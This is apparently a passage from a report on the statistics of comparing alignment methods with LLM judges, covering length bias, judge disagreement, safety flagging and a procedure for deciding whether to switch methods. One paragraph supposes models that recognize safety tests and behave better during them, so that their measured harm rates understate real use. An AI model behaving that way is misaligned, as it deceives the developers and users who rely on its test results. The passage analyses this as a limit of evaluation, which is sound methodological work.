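|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaPO*, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| | Arena-Hard | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Sun, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | 39.5% | 37.7% |
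| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| Sun, Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 66.9% | 73.1% |

In Sun's tests, SimPO's responses were about 8% shorter than DPO's. On both base models, DPO had the higher ordinary win rate, but SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate. Sun gives no intervals. In *AlphaPO*, each AlpacaEval win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their win rates would also have a standard error of 1.4 points, and SimPO's length-controlled lead of 2.9 points would be barely significant. Its deficit on Arena-Hard is well within the noise.

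A developer should decide how much length matters before seeing such results, because afterwards they can easily pick the measure that favours their preferred method. Tuning creates a similar problem. Sun's method, DPOP, beat SimPO by 2.3 points on Llama, but Sun chose DPOP's settings by their scores on the same test, and the fifth-best setting scored half a point below SimPO.

Style has the most influence when two responses are otherwise close, which seems to be common. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare 15 models with a reference model on AlpacaEval's prompts. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict in 58.3% of the comparisons. How much style matters also depends on the judge's instructions, as Wei and colleagues found for length bias. Yorke notes that Arena-Hard's documentation now recommends Gemini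 2.5 as the judge, with a statistical correction for style. New scores may therefore not be comparable with older ones.

### What a second judge adds

Without human labels, researchers usually check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this check on 4,000 human-voted comparisons between nine chatbots. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each judge's ranking matched the human one. Tau is 1 if every pair of chatbots is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed.

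| Judge | Kendall's tau | Significant verdicts, out of 23 pairs | Of those, matching the human winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

The 23 pairs are those with a statistically clear winner in the human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made one mistake, on the same pair, so requiring them to agree didn't help. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them left only eight conclusions, seven of them right. Agreement helped by filtering out a poor judge's mistakes, but it left most comparisons undecided. A developer without human labels also wouldn't know which judge was poor.

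More verdicts would not have fixed the weaker judges. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to settle on the human winner in 8 of the 23 pairs and Luna in 16, because their verdicts favored the other chatbot or showed almost no preference.

A judge can disagree with human voters and still be right. Opus and Sonnet, for example, may have rejected wrong answers that voters found appealing. Chatbots from different companies also probably differ more in style than two models trained from the same base, so judges might disagree less when comparing alignment methods. Even so, a lead that depends on which judge is used is a weak reason to change a training method.

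### Safety needs its own comparison

Rare failures barely change an average win rate. If one method's model gives harmful responses to 1% of risky prompts and another's to 0.5%, the difference is too small to detect in an average with a standard error of 1.8 points. Developers therefore need to test safety separately, on prompts likely to cause harmful responses. But when such responses are rare, most of the responses the judge flags as harmful can be false alarms.

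Suppose each model answers 1,000 risky prompts, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones.

| | RLHF model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| **All flags** | **28.8** | **24.4** |

The DPO model is half as likely to respond harmfully, but it gets only 15% fewer flags. The judge might also raise more false alarms on the DPO model, for example because that model describes the danger when it refuses. If the false-alarm rate on that model were 3% instead of 2%, it would get 34.4 flags and look worse.

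False alarms also add noise. If the two models' results are independent, detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 4,700 prompts per model with a perfect judge and about 21,000 with this judge. It is easier to have people review all the flagged responses, since there are only about 53 here. That removes the false alarms and leaves 9 harmful responses from one model and 4.5 from the other. To estimate how many harmful responses the judge missed, people also have to check a random sample of the unflagged ones, and the sample must be large because misses are so rare.

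Bowyer and colleagues point out that if none of 100 responses is harmful, the usual formula gives a confidence interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. With 1,000 responses, its upper end is still 0.4%, a rate that could mean many harmful responses from a model with millions of users.

None of these intervals accounts for a model that recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. Suppose two models both misbehave in 2% of real conversations, but only 0.2% of the time when they recognize a test. If the first recognizes 20% of the test prompts and the second 80%, their measured rates are 1.64% and 0.56%. The second model looks about three times safer, although both misbehave equally often in real conversations. More prompts would only narrow the intervals around these wrong rates, and perfect human graders would get the same rates.

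An uncertainty interval in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, can account for the number of prompts and the judge's known errors, but not for a difference between how the model behaves in tests and in use. To estimate that difference, the developer would need evidence from outside the test, such as a comparison with real conversations.

### Deciding whether to switch methods

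A developer can combine these checks in the following order:

1. **Set the terms.** Decide how large a lead would justify switching, how to treat length, and whether the choice is between two trained models or two methods. Training-run variation matters only for methods.
2. **Compare safety first.** Have people review the flagged responses. If the interval for harmful responses extends beyond an acceptable rate, buy more risky prompts or postpone the switch.
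3. **Look for judge bias.** Recalculate the lead with length control and with a second judge. If the lead disappears or reverses, buy human labels for both models' responses before paying for more verdicts.
4. **Find the larger source of noise.** Compare the variance from prompts with the variance from training runs, and spend money where it reduces the total most.
5. **Decide.** Adopt the new method if the whole interval lies above the lead set in step 1. If the interval contains only differences too small to matter, choose the cheaper method. Otherwise keep both methods available and collect more evidence if the decision is worth the cost.

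In the example, prompts contribute a variance of 3.1 and training runs 4.5, so it is better to spend money on extra runs than on extra prompts unless the runs cost much more. With three runs per method and 3,220 prompts, a lead of 4 points would have an interval of 1.0 to 7.0. That would justify adopting DPO if any lead were enough and the judge were unbiased. If the switch required a lead of at least 2 points, the developer would still have to keep both methods available.

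Ruling out a bias of 3 points is harder. Suppose the difference between the judge's and people's verdicts on which model did better has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. Human labels on 200 prompts would measure the average bias with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too imprecise to detect a bias of 3 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 labelled prompts. For a lead this small, it may make more sense to keep both methods and choose between them on cost than to pay for enough labels to find the better one.
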